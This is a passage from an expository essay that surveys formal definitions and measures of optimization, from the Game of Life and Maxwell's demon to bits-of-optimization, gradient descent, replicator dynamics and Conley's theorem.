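P corresponds to the target set, and the contexts supply the disturbances. A disturbance can also come later, if the context contains something that will hit the pattern after, say, a hundred steps. The basin is the largest set of contexts within which the pattern is robust for P. Under this definition, the board only has to reach P once and may then leave it. A stricter version requires the board to stay in P.

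They then worked through known patterns by hand. A block, a two-by-two square of live cells, stays unchanged because each cell has three live neighbours. They compared it to the bottle cap because it persists but is easy to destroy. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the board, and like a satellite, it doesn't return to its old path after a disturbance. They compared the eater to the ball in the valley because it can absorb gliders that arrive from the right direction and then regain its shape, so many different boards turn into a board with nothing but the eater.

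The exact definition turned out to be too broad. A lone live cell dies at the next step because it has no live neighbours. Adding one far from a block therefore soon leaves only the block, just as only the eater remains after it destroys a glider. In a correction to their post, they accept that every finite pattern is an optimizing system by this standard. One possible repair is to count only disturbances that affect the pattern itself. This would exclude the stray cell, which dies without touching the block, but include the glider, which disappears because it hits the eater.

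To assess retargetability, they ask whether small changes to a pattern would make it robust for different target sets within the same contexts. A glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can send them into a different quarter of the board after a simple rotation. A computer built from live cells can produce a different output when given a different input. From the computer example, they inferred that robustness and retargetability may conflict, because if a small change to the input gives the computer a new target, a stray glider that alters the input can do so by accident.

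This conjecture is plausible but unproven, and they don't say how large any such trade-off is. They also don't define "small", either for changes or for target sets. Candidate measures include the number of boards in the set, the number of live cells, and the length of the shortest description. A rotation changes many cells but has a short description, so whether the glider gun counts as easy to retarget depends on which measure is used.

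### How reversible physics limits convergence

The Game of Life, unlike physics, is not reversible. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022) points out that two different boards can turn into the same board. For example, a board with one live cell and a board with none are both empty a step later, so the empty board doesn't reveal which one came before it. The laws of physics are reversible, at least to an extremely good approximation, which means that the exact present state of a closed system determines its past as well as its future.

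Physicists call such an exact state a microstate. Under reversible laws, two microstates can never merge, because the merged state would have two pasts. A thousand different starting microstates therefore remain a thousand different microstates, and they can't all fit into a target set of ten. If the system is also closed and has a finite number of microstates, every run eventually returns to its starting point.

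Reversibility is a serious problem for Flint's definition if the definition is applied to every detail of a closed system. Reversible dynamics never merge two microstates into one, so if every microstate in the basin ends up in the target set, the target set must contain at least as many microstates as the basin, but the definition requires it to contain fewer. Flint discusses the milder problem that a sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and everything in it decays. Flint suggests assuming an outside power source or limiting the definition to a finite time. A time limit doesn't solve the reversibility problem, because merging is ruled out at every step.

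The imaginary one-way bottle cap has the same difficulty. If it needed no power and left no trace of its operation, it would gather the water without changing anything else, so many microstates would turn into few.

The solution is that only part of the system converges. A ball rolling into a valley warms the ground by friction, and the motion of the ground's atoms preserves the information about where the ball started. Without friction or air resistance, the ball would roll up the other side and back forever. When the ball is at the bottom, it has only a small set of possible positions, but the atoms around it can be arranged in an enormous number of ways.

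### Three ways to lower a part's entropy

Entropy measures the spread of a random choice, but it can also measure how many states are possible for a part of the world. With N equally likely states, the entropy is log₂ N bits. Convergence lowers it because fewer states are possible at the end than at the start. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system tends not to fall, so something else has to offset this decrease. In 2025 Daniel C, who works on algorithmic thermodynamics with Aram Ebtekar, distinguished three ways to offset it.

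Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment about a gas in a box, illustrates all three. A wall divides the box into left and right halves, and a demon operates a door in the wall. Suppose the box holds four molecules, each equally likely to be on either side. If we count only which side each molecule is on, they can be arranged in 2⁴ = 16 ways, so their entropy is 4 bits. The demon wants all of them on the right, which leaves one arrangement and an entropy of 0 bits.

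**Shedding heat.** Instead of using the door, the demon could push the molecules to the right with a piston. This heats the gas, which passes the heat to its surroundings, where the atoms then have more possible arrangements. The gas loses 4 bits of entropy, and the surroundings gain at least as much. Builders do something similar when they turn food into work and body heat, and so does a thermostat's heating and cooling unit.

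**Filling a memory.** The demon could instead watch the molecules and open the door only when one approaches from the left. A molecule that is now on the right either started there or came through the door. The gas looks the same in both cases, so under reversible laws the difference must survive somewhere else, and if the demon gives off no heat it survives in the demon's memory. With one molecule and one blank bit of memory, there are two possible histories:

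| Molecule before | Memory before | Molecule after | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | right | 1 |
| right | 0 | right | 0 |

Two starting states lead to two end states, so no states have merged. With four molecules, the memory ends up in one of 16 states and its entropy rises from 0 to 4 bits. A demon with a million blank bits can sort at most a million such molecules before it has to clear its memory. Clearing is also reversible, so the record has to go somewhere else, for example into the surroundings as heat.

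**Using information it already has.** Suppose the demon's memory already records which side each molecule is on. The gas and the memory each have 16 possible states, but the pair has only 16, because each arrangement of the gas goes with one record. The entropy of the pair is the sum of the two entropies minus the information they share, which is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 bits. The demon uses the record to move every molecule to the right. The gas now has 0 bits, the memory still has 4, and they share no information, so the total is still 0 + 4 − 0 = 4 bits. Neither the memory nor the surroundings has gained any entropy.

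Daniel C notes that a demon that fills its memory can be seen as first copying information about the gas and then using it:

| | Gas | Memory | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After copying | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After sorting | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

So even a demon that starts with the information depends on blank memory that it, or whatever gave it the record, used up earlier. The demon can use the record only once, because afterwards the record describes where the molecules used to be.

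These sums depend on probabilities, but how much the demon can still sort should depend on its memory, not on what an observer believes about that memory. Algorithmic thermodynamics replaces probabilities with the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the state. Suppose a demon has sorted a thousand molecules, and its thousand-bit record alternates between left and right. The demon can compress the record to "repeat left, right 500 times" and use the freed space to sort more molecules. A record with no pattern cannot be compressed, whatever an observer believes about it.

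The same idea applies to the other two ways. A demon that finds a pattern in the information it is about to discard can compress that information first and give off less heat, if it does so before the heat spreads out and the pattern is lost. And a demon that knows a short program for the positions of the molecules needs to store only that program. Program lengths depend somewhat on the programming language, though Daniel C reports an argument that the effect is small for realistic computers. No general method finds the shortest program for every record, so a demon may have more usable space than it can ever discover.

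Flint's definition is compatible with reversible physics if it is amended so that the basin and the target set are sets of states of only part of the system, such as the position of the ball or the arrangement of the bricks, while the rest absorbs the entropy. One statement of the definition already refers to "some part of the universe" moving towards the target set. The amendment doesn't bring back a separate optimizer, since the warm ground under the ball isn't steering it. But anyone who applies the definition now has to specify which part of the system is supposed to converge, and the closed system itself doesn't determine which part that is.

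## Optimization as reaching states that were improbable

Flint's definition separates systems that converge from systems that don't, but sets no threshold for the size of the target set. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* quantifies how small the target is. Alex Altair developed the idea in *Draft*, an unfinished introduction to optimization posted in 2023. In both accounts, a system optimizes to the degree that it reaches states that rank high in some ordering and were unlikely beforehand.

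The state ordering ranks all the states of a system by some criterion, with ties allowed. Altair avoids calling it a preference ordering because nobody has to hold the preference. When a space probe rolls into a crater, for example, the ordering ranks lower positions higher, although neither the probe nor the crater wants anything. The baseline distribution P gives the probability of each state in the absence of optimization. The amount of optimization in a state x is then

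Opt(x) = −log₂ P(a state that ranks at least as high as x)

The unit is the bit. Each extra bit means that the baseline probability of doing this well is half as large.

### Counting the bits

Suppose there are eight equally likely states, ranked without ties. Only one state in eight is as good as the best, so reaching it takes 3 bits. The second best takes 2 bits, because two states in eight are at least that good, and the fourth best takes 1 bit. The worst takes 0 bits, since every state is at least as good.

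Altair's other example is three coin flips, ranked by the number of heads. Three heads has a probability of 1/8 and counts for 3 bits. Two heads counts for 1 bit, because half of the eight possible sequences contain at least two heads. One head counts for 0.19 bits.

If the five options are equally likely under the baseline, their numbers are:

| Option | Score | Chance of doing at least as well | Bits |
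|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1/5 | 2.32 |
| B, C | 9 | 3/5 | 0.74 |
| D | 4 | 4/5 | 0.32 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Moving from B to A raises the score by one point and adds 1.58 bits, while moving from D to B raises it by five points and adds only 0.42. The formula depends on a state's rank, not on how far its score is above the next one down. If A's score rose to a million, A would still count for 2.32 bits.

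For a system that changes over time, Altair subtracts the earlier state's bits from the later state's. Going from D to A is 2 bits of optimization, and going back is −2. Altair expects this difference to be more useful than the number for a single state, partly because even an average state has some bits. An option picked at random from the five has 0.82 bits on average, although nothing has optimized it.

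These bits are related to the entropy that Maxwell's demon must get rid of. If we rank arrangements of the demon's four molecules by how many are on the right, having all four there counts for 4 bits, which is also how much entropy the gas loses. Yudkowsky's example is a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch from an unknown position into the one that saves the world requires releasing one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, but people don't care where the photon goes. If they cared equally about every detail of the world, the second law would rule out optimization. The ordering of states therefore determines which part of a system has to converge, a choice that Flint's definition leaves open.

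Unlike the maximising model, this account counts a system that reaches B as having optimized a little even though A was available, and it doesn't require anything in the system to choose or compare options. But it still needs a complete ranking. Suppose the libertine's life with an extra dinner, the same life without it, and the monk's life are all equally likely. Reaching the first counts as 1.58 bits of optimization if the monk's life is worse, and 0.58 bits if the monk's life is at least as good. If the monk's life isn't ranked against the first, the formula gives no answer. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that an ordering alone can show that a system is moving up, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize requires more, such as probabilities.

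The account also drops the assumption that only attainable payoffs count. If we add 95 options that score 0 and make all 100 options equally likely, A goes from 2.32 bits to 6.64, although the attainable payoffs are the same. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay objects that the number depends mostly on the size of the problem space. That is fair for an equal-weight baseline, but the new options would make almost no difference if the baseline gave them almost no probability.

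### How the number depends on the baseline

With continuous states, even "equally likely" depends on the choice of variable. If colder is better and a room between 0 and 40 degrees ends up at 0.2, the result counts as 7.6 bits of optimization when every temperature is equally likely, but 15.3 bits when every squared temperature is equally likely. Someone therefore has to choose the probabilities first, and after that, relabelling the states doesn't change the result.

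Altair accepts that the choice of baseline depends on what one wants to compare the system with. If probes are sent to a planet covered in fog, an observer who expects smooth ground will be surprised that they roll long distances and gather in clusters. An observer with a map of the craters expects this, so on that baseline the probes have hardly optimized. For a rocket that carries samples back to Earth, the baseline could give equal probability to every place in the space around the two planets, or only to the orbits that its fuel could reach from the launch site. The rocket counts as doing fewer bits of optimization when the baseline assumes more.

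The number of bits credited to the thermostat likewise depends on which heater it is compared with. Suppose the room gets within a degree of 20 on one day in 512 with the heater stuck off, one day in 64 with it stuck on, and one day in 4 with it switching at random. A working thermostat that keeps the room exactly one degree from 20 then gets 9, 6 or 2 bits against these baselines, respectively.

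A summary of the essay in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* uses as its counterfactual how likely the result would be without the process. Filan's cases apply here again. If a second robot would carry the ball down the valley in the first one's absence, the first robot gets 0 bits, even though it does all the work. A bottle cap gets many bits, because without it the water would probably not stay in the bottle.

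In Yudkowsky's own wording, the baseline assumes that there are no optimization processes around. This handles both cases better, since it removes both robots and leaves the cap in place, but it requires knowing in advance which things are optimizers. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through ten junctions, each with three ways out, and only one of the 59,049 possible sequences of turns gets you there. Measured against a driver who turns at random, your friend's driving counts as nearly 16 bits of optimization. But you never expected your friend to turn at random. To construct this baseline, you have to set aside your friend's purpose while keeping the car, the roads and the ability to drive, and the formula doesn't specify how to do that.

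*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposals of this kind, drew a related objection in its comments. If the number measures surprise, learning how an optimizer works should make it less of an optimizer, and nothing would count as an optimizer to someone who knew everything. The reply was that the number measures how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer. Suppose a messy room has one chance in 2,048 of becoming tidy by itself. A robot that tidies it gets 11 bits, however well its owner understands the robot. Greater confidence that the room would have stayed messy without the robot raises the number.

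This answers the objection about knowledge of the robot, but not the one about knowing everything. In a deterministic world, someone who knew every detail of the room would know whether it would become tidy without the robot. The baseline probability would be 1 or 0, and the robot would get either no bits or infinitely many. Any other number requires a range of cases, such as 2,048 messy rooms left alone, of which one ends up tidy. Optimization is then a property of how the robot performs across those rooms. Flint's definition also involves many starting states, so a single run isn't enough for either account.

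### Results without effort

The number of bits doesn't measure how hard the result was to achieve. Another comment on the 2023 review imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both buttons take the same effort to press, but the first counts for far more bits.

The formula also leaves out how many attempts a system made. Drawing a thousand options at random and keeping the best will typically reach about the top thousandth, which is 10 bits, and a million draws will reach about 20. Someone who sees immediately how to reach the top thousandth also gets 10 bits. In the discussion *how to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the formula replies that it already accounts for time and memory, because an AI that runs out of either before finishing achieves nothing. That reply works for comparing two systems with the same time and memory limits,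 but not for comparing a quick success with a slow one.

One remedy is to compare the actual search with a blind one. Doing as well as a result of b bits takes 2ᵇ random draws on average. If the system tried n options, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two is

log₂(2ᵇ/n) = b − log₂ n

A system that reaches 20 bits after a thousand tries is thus about 10 bits better than blind search, which scores near zero. This seems a better measure of skill, but it only applies where we can count tries, and a ball rolling into a valley makes none. Yudkowsky distinguishes the two ideas and uses "intelligence" only for optimization that is efficient and works across many domains.

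He also wants to use the bits as evidence of an optimizer. The more improbable a result would be without one, the more strongly it suggests one, provided that nobody fitted the ordering to the result afterwards. But a comment on the essay points out that this conclusion also depends on what an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though a result that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. The objection is correct, so the number can't serve as a test for optimizers without a hypothesis about how powerful they are.

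*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a later measure, adapting a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The measure works with either a known utility function or a class of candidates, so the preference ordering need not be known beforehand.

### Counting utility as well as rank

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tries to account for how much outcomes differ in utility. Reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. The proposal multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by how far its utility exceeds the worst outcome's, then adds up the results. It replaces the probability in Yudkowsky's formula with the share of this total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

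The proposal fails on its own example. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the best and second best make up all of it. The second best therefore gets 0 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

According to the review, another fault is that adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with zero probability can make the number as low as one likes. The definition doesn't quite imply this. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the differences between the real outcomes matter less, and the number approaches the one based on rank. In the five-option example, A's number would rise from 1.68 bits to 2.32. The complaint is still justified, because an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the number.

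Such a measure is hard to find for a general reason. Suppose a lottery's number is the average of the numbers for its outcomes, and is higher exactly when expected utility is higher. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the numbers for the outcomes can then differ from the utilities only in their zero point and unit, so the measure is expected utility on a different scale. Yudkowsky's number averages over outcomes but doesn't always agree with expected utility. In the five-option example, an even chance of A or E averages 1.16 bits and a score of 5, whereas B for certain has 0.74 bits and a score of 9.

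### Optimization as shortening a description

The 2023 review explains John Wentworth's different way of connecting utility with bits. A code represents each state of the world as a string of bits. If M gives the probability of each state, the code that is shortest on average uses about −log₂ M(x) bits for state x, so likely states get short strings. Wentworth chooses M to fit the optimizer's goals instead of the facts. For a team of builders, M would give a high probability to a house and a low probability to piles of timber, so the timber would need a longer description. The builders then shorten the description of the site by building the house.

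To turn any utility function u on a finite set of states into such a model, let

M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(y), summed over all states y

This is softmax with 2 as the base. Taking logarithms gives a description length of log₂ Z − u(x) for each state. If an action leads to state x with probability P(x), its expected description length is

−Σ P(x) · log₂ M(x) = log₂ Z − Σ P(x) · u(x)

Since log₂ Z is the same for every action, the action with the shortest expected description also has the highest expected utility. Conversely, any model M that gives every state positive probability corresponds to the utility function log₂ M(x).

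In the five-option example, Z is 1,024 + 512 + 512 + 16 + 1 = 2,065, and its base-2 logarithm is 11.01. A takes 1.01 bits to describe, B and C take 2.01 each, D takes 7.01 and E takes 11.01. Each extra point of score shortens the description by exactly one bit, whereas under Yudkowsky's formula a point could be worth 1.58 bits or less than a tenth of one. A good state also gets more bits under Yudkowsky's formula, because it is improbable under his baseline, but fewer under Wentworth's model, which makes it probable.

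One can interpret this as trying to make the world resemble the model M. The expected description length is the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from M. If physics fixes the entropy, the optimizer can only bring P closer to M. If the optimizer can also lower the entropy, the best plan may not resemble M at all. For example, always taking A gives an expected length of 1.01 bits, while taking each option with its probability under M gives 1.56 bits. So the interpretation fits softmax, which matches M exactly, better than it fits a maximiser, which does so only when it can't reduce the randomness of the outcome.

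The review accepts the proof but doubts that it gives a useful measure of optimization, since the proof only adds a constant to utility and reverses the sign. If every score doubles, the maximizer makes the same choices, but the gap between A and B grows from one bit to two, so the number of bits depends on an arbitrary unit. Yudkowsky's measure avoids this by ignoring the distances between scores, so it treats a narrow improvement and an enormous one alike. Wentworth's definition of optimizing is broader than maximizing. It counts any step that shortens the expected description, so a process that improves gradually qualifies, even if no part of it is a separate optimizer. A room whose temperature gets closer to 20 degrees at every step is optimizing in this sense, under a model that makes temperatures nearer 20 more probable.

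### Scrambling a system's parts

Another proposal divides a system into two parts and tests whether the correlation between their states makes the whole system's future less uncertain. The test makes the parts independent while keeping each part's own probabilities the same. If the system's future is then more uncertain, the correlation was producing some optimization, and the increase in entropy measures how much. This approach needs neither an ordering of states nor a picture of the world without the optimizer.

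Suppose a room can be hot, warm or cold, and its thermostat can be on high, low or off. High warms the room by one step, low keeps it at the same temperature, and off lets it cool by one step. Meanwhile, the thermostat switches to high if the room is currently cold, low if it is warm, and off if it is hot.

The system starts in one of three matching states with equal probability: a cold room with the thermostat on high, a warm room with it on low, or a hot room with it off. At the next moment the room is warm in all three cases and only the thermostat's setting is uncertain, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Scrambling makes all nine combinations equally likely at the start. These lead to seven combinations at the next moment, two of them twice as likely as each of the others, so the entropy is 2.73 bits. The match between thermostat and room therefore lowers the entropy at the next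 moment by about 1.1 bits.

Suppose a better thermostat also switches to low when its current setting is about to make the room warm. All three matching states then lead to a warm room with the thermostat on low. The entropy is 0, compared with 2.2 bits after scrambling, so the better thermostat gets 2.2 bits.

These numbers depend on starting with thermostats that already suit their rooms. If all nine combinations are equally likely at the start, scrambling changes nothing and both thermostats get 0. The proposal fixes this by running the system for one step from there before making the comparison, which lets the thermostat respond to the room. The first thermostat still gets 0 and the better one gets 1.1 bits. These scores are reasonable because the first thermostat reacts too late. Unless the room starts warm with the thermostat on low, the room goes from cold to hot and back forever.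 With the better thermostat, every starting combination ends with a warm room.

This measure gives a bottle cap 0 bits if the cap is always in place, because a part that never varies leaves nothing to scramble. It gives a thermostat some bits for responding to the room even if the response makes the room freezing, because the measure doesn't depend on which temperatures are good. Because it uses the entropy of the whole system, it can't show which of the two parts controls the other.

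The method has not worked for continuous temperatures, where entropy depends on the choice of variable, just as the size of a target set does. A version that used variance instead of entropy always gave zero for a simple continuous thermostat.

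## Natural selection and gradient descent as update rules

The number of bits in a result measures how unlikely it was, but not how a process reached it. The thermostat and the square-root program both work in small steps, each starting from the state the last one produced. An update rule specifies how the present state of a process becomes the next one, and some mathematicians define an optimizer as such a rule.

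Shiebler (2021), in *Generalized Optimization*, gives such a definition before extending several methods with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how functions combine. The methods minimise a loss, which is like a score except that lower values are better. If l is a loss that depends on n numbers, an optimizer for l with dimension k is any continuous function

d : ℝᵏⁿ → ℝᵏⁿ

The state s consists of k lists of n numbers. The first list, x, is the current candidate, and any other lists serve as memory. The function d gives the direction and speed at which the state changes. There are two ways to run it:

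- Continuously: ds/dt = d(s)
- In steps: s_next = s + α · d(s), where α is the step size

Gradient descent has dimension 1 and uses d(x) = −∇l(x), where the gradient ∇l lists the slope of l in each variable. Momentum has dimension 2 and uses

d(x, y) = (y, −y − ∇l(x))

Here x behaves like the position of a ball and y like its velocity. The slope accelerates the ball downhill, and the term −y slows it like friction. Newton's method has dimension 1 again. With a single variable, it divides the slope by the curvature, so d(x) = −l′(x)/l″(x).

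Shiebler also defines a scheme, which takes any loss and returns an optimizer for it. A scheme resembles a selection function, but it returns an update rule instead of a set of acceptable options. This suits step-by-step processes better. The climber on a row of five options needed five selection functions, one for each starting point, but needs only one update rule.

A scheme's behaviour can depend on the units of measurement as well as the loss. Suppose we convert a length x from centimetres to millimetres. The loss now changes a tenth as much per unit, and each unit is a tenth as long, so gradient descent with the same α moves 100 times more slowly. Newton's method takes the same steps in either unit. Shiebler proves that this holds for every invertible linear change of variables, whereas gradient descent is guaranteed to be unaffected only by changes that preserve distances, such as rotations.

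### Where a run ends

Consider a loss with two valleys:

l(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x

The loss has two minima, −0.31 near x = −1.04 and 0.29 near x = 0.96, with a local maximum of 1.01 near x = 0.08 between them. Starting from x = 0.5, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves to 0.62, 0.74 and 0.85, then settles near 0.96, the higher of the two minima. An optimizer that always picked the lowest loss would end near −1.04 wherever it started.

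The ending also depends on the rule. Run continuously, with momentum starting at rest, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | Start | End | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −0.5 | −1.04 | −0.31 |
| Gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Gradient descent | 2 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Momentum | 2 | −1.04 | −0.31 |
| Newton's method | 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.01 |

When the ball starts at 2, momentum carries it through the nearer valley and over the hump. Its loss rises on the way up, but the loss plus y²/2, which corresponds to the ball's total energy, never rises, because it changes at a rate of −y².

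Newton's method moves toward a point where the slope is zero. From 0.5, that point is the top of the hump, so the method ends with a higher loss than it started with. Shiebler introduces these methods with convex losses, which have no humps, and remarks that people usually choose rules that bring the loss closer to its minimum. But the definition of an optimizer doesn't require this, so even the rule d(x) = 0, which never changes x, is an optimizer for every loss.

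Step size also affects whether gradient descent converges. On the loss x², gradient descent with a step size of 0.4 divides x by five at every step. With a step size of 1, it turns 3 into −3 and −3 back into 3, forever. The continuous version uses the same function d but approaches zero from any starting point.

### Selection with constant fitness

For natural selection, the state can be the list of shares that different types have in a population. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, assumes that the number of individuals of type i grows at a rate of fᵢ times the present number, where fᵢ is the type's fitness. If pᵢ is the type's share of the whole population, then

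dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄), where f̄ = Σ pⱼ · fⱼ

This is the replicator equation. A type's share grows when its fitness is above the mean fitness f̄ and shrinks when it is below.

If each type's fitness is constant, the mean changes only because the shares change:

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ · pᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄) = Σ pᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄)²

The second step subtracts f̄ · Σ pᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄), which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. The right-hand side is the variance of fitness, so mean fitness rises at a rate equal to that variance and stops rising only when all the types present are equally fit.

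Suppose the five options A to E are types with fitnesses of 10, 9, 9, 4 and 0, and each starts with a fifth of the population. The mean fitness is 6.4 and initially rises at a rate of 14.64. Since each type's numbers grow exponentially, the shares after a time t are exactly the softmax probabilities at a temperature of 1/t. At time 1, A has 57.5% of the population and the mean fitness is 9.57. As t grows, the temperature falls towards zero and A's share approaches 100%.

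Unlike softmax, selection can't increase the share of a type that is absent from the population. If A starts with a share of zero, it stays at zero, and B and C divide the population in the proportion they started with. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) calls the replicator equation "non-innovative" for this reason.

*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) explains that, with constant fitness, selection also takes the steepest route upwards if one measures distance between populations in a particular way. A change of vᵢ in a type's share pᵢ adds vᵢ²/pᵢ to the squared distance, so adding one percentage point to a rare type counts as a longer move than adding it to a common one. With this distance, the replicator equation is exactly gradient ascent on mean fitness. A different distance measure would give a different steepest route.

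### When fitness depends on the population

A type's fitness often depends on how common the other types are. Mean fitness then changes at a rate of

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ · dpᵢ/dt + Σ pᵢ · dfᵢ/dt

The first sum still equals the variance. The second measures how much the types' fitnesses change as the population changes, and it can be negative.

Suppose each altruist gives up 1 unit of fitness so that a random member of a large population gains 3. If a is the share of altruists, everyone receives 3a on average. Above a baseline that everyone shares, altruists therefore have a fitness of 3a − 1, selfish individuals have 3a, and the population mean is 2a. Selfish individuals always do better, so their share grows and mean fitness falls. When half the population is altruistic, the first sum is 0.25 and the second is −0.75, so the mean falls at a rate of 0.5.

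Ronald Fisher stated in 1930 that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. Later readers, beginning with George Price, took him to mean only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes directly from selection. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, explains that mean fitness would rise if the environment stayed fixed, but the environment includes the population's own composition, which selection changes.

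Baez gives a version that holds even when fitness depends on the population. The squared speed at which the shares change, measured with the distance described above, equals the variance of fitness. Variance therefore causes change, though not necessarily improvement. The theorem is too general to distinguish natural selection from other processes. If we define the fitness of each quantity as its growth rate divided by its size, the theorem holds for any quantities that stay positive and change at rates fixed by their present values, such as the water levels in a row of leaking tanks.

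Selection can still increase a score when it lowers mean fitness. In the selfish population, that score is the share of selfish individuals, which only ever rises. In other cases, mean fitness itself rises. If a driver's fitness is the share of people who drive on the same side of the road, mean fitness rises until everyone uses the side that began with the majority. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* gives a general condition for selection to increase a score. If there is a function V of the shares whose slope with respect to each share pᵢ is the fitness fᵢ, then selection climbs V by the steepest route, and V rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. In the driving example, V is half the mean fitness.

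### Copying errors

The replicator equation assumes that offspring are of the same type as their parents. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) study a two-type model with copying errors. The fitter type, A₁, sometimes produces A₂ by mistake. A₂ never produces A₁, and all its faulty copies die. A type's replacement rate is its fitness multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that are correct copies.

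Suppose A₁ has a fitness of 10 and copies itself correctly half the time, while A₂ has a fitness of 6 and copies itself correctly 95% of the time. Their replacement rates are 5 and 5.7. A population of 100 A₁ becomes 500 A₁ and 500 A₂, and then 2,500 A₁ and 5,350 A₂. Mean fitness falls from 10 to 8 to about 7.3, and keeps falling towards 6 as A₁'s share goes to zero, even though the environment hasn't changed.

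A₁ survives only if it copies itself correctly more than 57% of the time, which gives it a replacement rate above 5.7. Bull and colleagues call this limit the error threshold. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* explains the related idea of "survival of the flattest", in which populations with many copying errors settle among slower-growing types whose mutants do almost as well.

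Selection does not always maximise the average replacement rate either, although the average does rise in this example, from 5 towards 5.7. Suppose instead that A₁ copies itself correctly 70% of the time, so that its replacement rate is 7. The population now settles at about 30% A₁, because copying errors keep producing new A₂. The average replacement rate falls from 7 to about 6.1 if the population starts as all A₁, and rises from 5.7 to the same level if it starts as almost all A₂. Both populations get steadily closer to the final mixture, so closeness to that mixture is a score, but one can write it down only after working out where the population will settle.

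### A population that goes in circles

In a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one other and loses to the third. Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. If a win adds 1 to fitness and a loss subtracts 1, rock's fitness is s − p, paper's is r − s and scissors' is p − r. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the replicator equation gives:

| | Share | Fitness | Rate of change |
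|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.09 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 |

Paper spreads because rock is common. Once paper is common, scissors spread, and then rock does. Mean fitness is always zero because every win is another player's loss. Selection raises the mean at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, which is 0.04 at these shares, but the types' changing fitnesses lower it at the same rate.

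The product r · p · s also stays constant, as *The Replicator Dynamics of Zero-Sum Games Arise from a Novel Poisson Algebra* (2021) notes. Its logarithm changes at a rate equal to the sum of the three growth rates, (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r) = 0. In this example the product is 0.03, so the population can't reach the even mixture, where the product is 1/27 (about 0.037), or lose a type, which would make the product zero. It circles the even mixture and returns to where it began.

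No score can rise all the way round such a loop, because it must return to its starting value when the population returns to its starting state. For the same reason, three options that beat each other in a circle cannot be ranked.

The closed loops depend on wins and losses being exactly equal. Suppose a win adds b and a loss subtracts c. The logarithm of the product then changes at a rate of

(b − c) · (1 − 3(rp + ps + sr))

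The second factor is positive unless the shares are equal. If b is larger than c, the product rises and the population spirals in to the even mixture. If c is larger, the population spirals out towards the edge, where one type after another makes up nearly the whole population. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) gives a theorem for games where each pairing has its own stakes. The population converges if the product of the three gains is larger than the product of the three losses, and circles if the two products are equal.

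*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) reports that random births and deaths also break the loops, making a finite population drift outwards even when wins and losses are equal. An exact loop is therefore an idealisation, though animals do show cycles of this kind. In the side-blotched lizard, different throat colours become common in turn. Sinervo and Lively's *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* connects the game with the different ways males compete for mates.

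### A general test for a score

A Lyapunov function is a continuous numerical function of the state that either never rises or never falls as the process runs. Mathematicians usually use the kind that never rises, but reversing its sign gives a score that never falls. Momentum's total energy is a Lyapunov function, and so is r · p · s in rock-paper-scissors, whichever way it moves. A constant function also qualifies, so the useful question is at which states a Lyapunov function can strictly rise.

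A state is chain recurrent if the process can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. This means that for every distance ε > 0 and time T, there is a route back to the state that follows the process for at least T before each jump, and each jump is shorter than ε. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) compares the jumps to rounding errors that an adversary manipulates to make us believe we are on a cycle. The chain recurrent states form the recurrent set.

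In rock-paper-scissors, a population of only rock players stays that way. Adding paper players, however few, leads to a population of nearly all paper. Adding a few scissors players then leads to nearly all scissors, and adding a few rock players leads back to nearly all rock. Every population with at least one type missing is therefore chain recurrent, even though those that change never return to their starting mix without such additions.

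Charles Conley proved in 1978 that these states are the only obstacle. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) states his theorem for any continuous flow on a compact space. A flow is a process that can run backwards as well as forwards in continuous time, and a shape in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. The possible shares of three types form a triangle that includes its edges, so the set of them is compact. The theorem guarantees a continuous function that strictly rises along every path outside the recurrent set and stays constant along every path inside it. *The random case of Conley's theorem* (Liu, 2007) extends this to processes with random influences.

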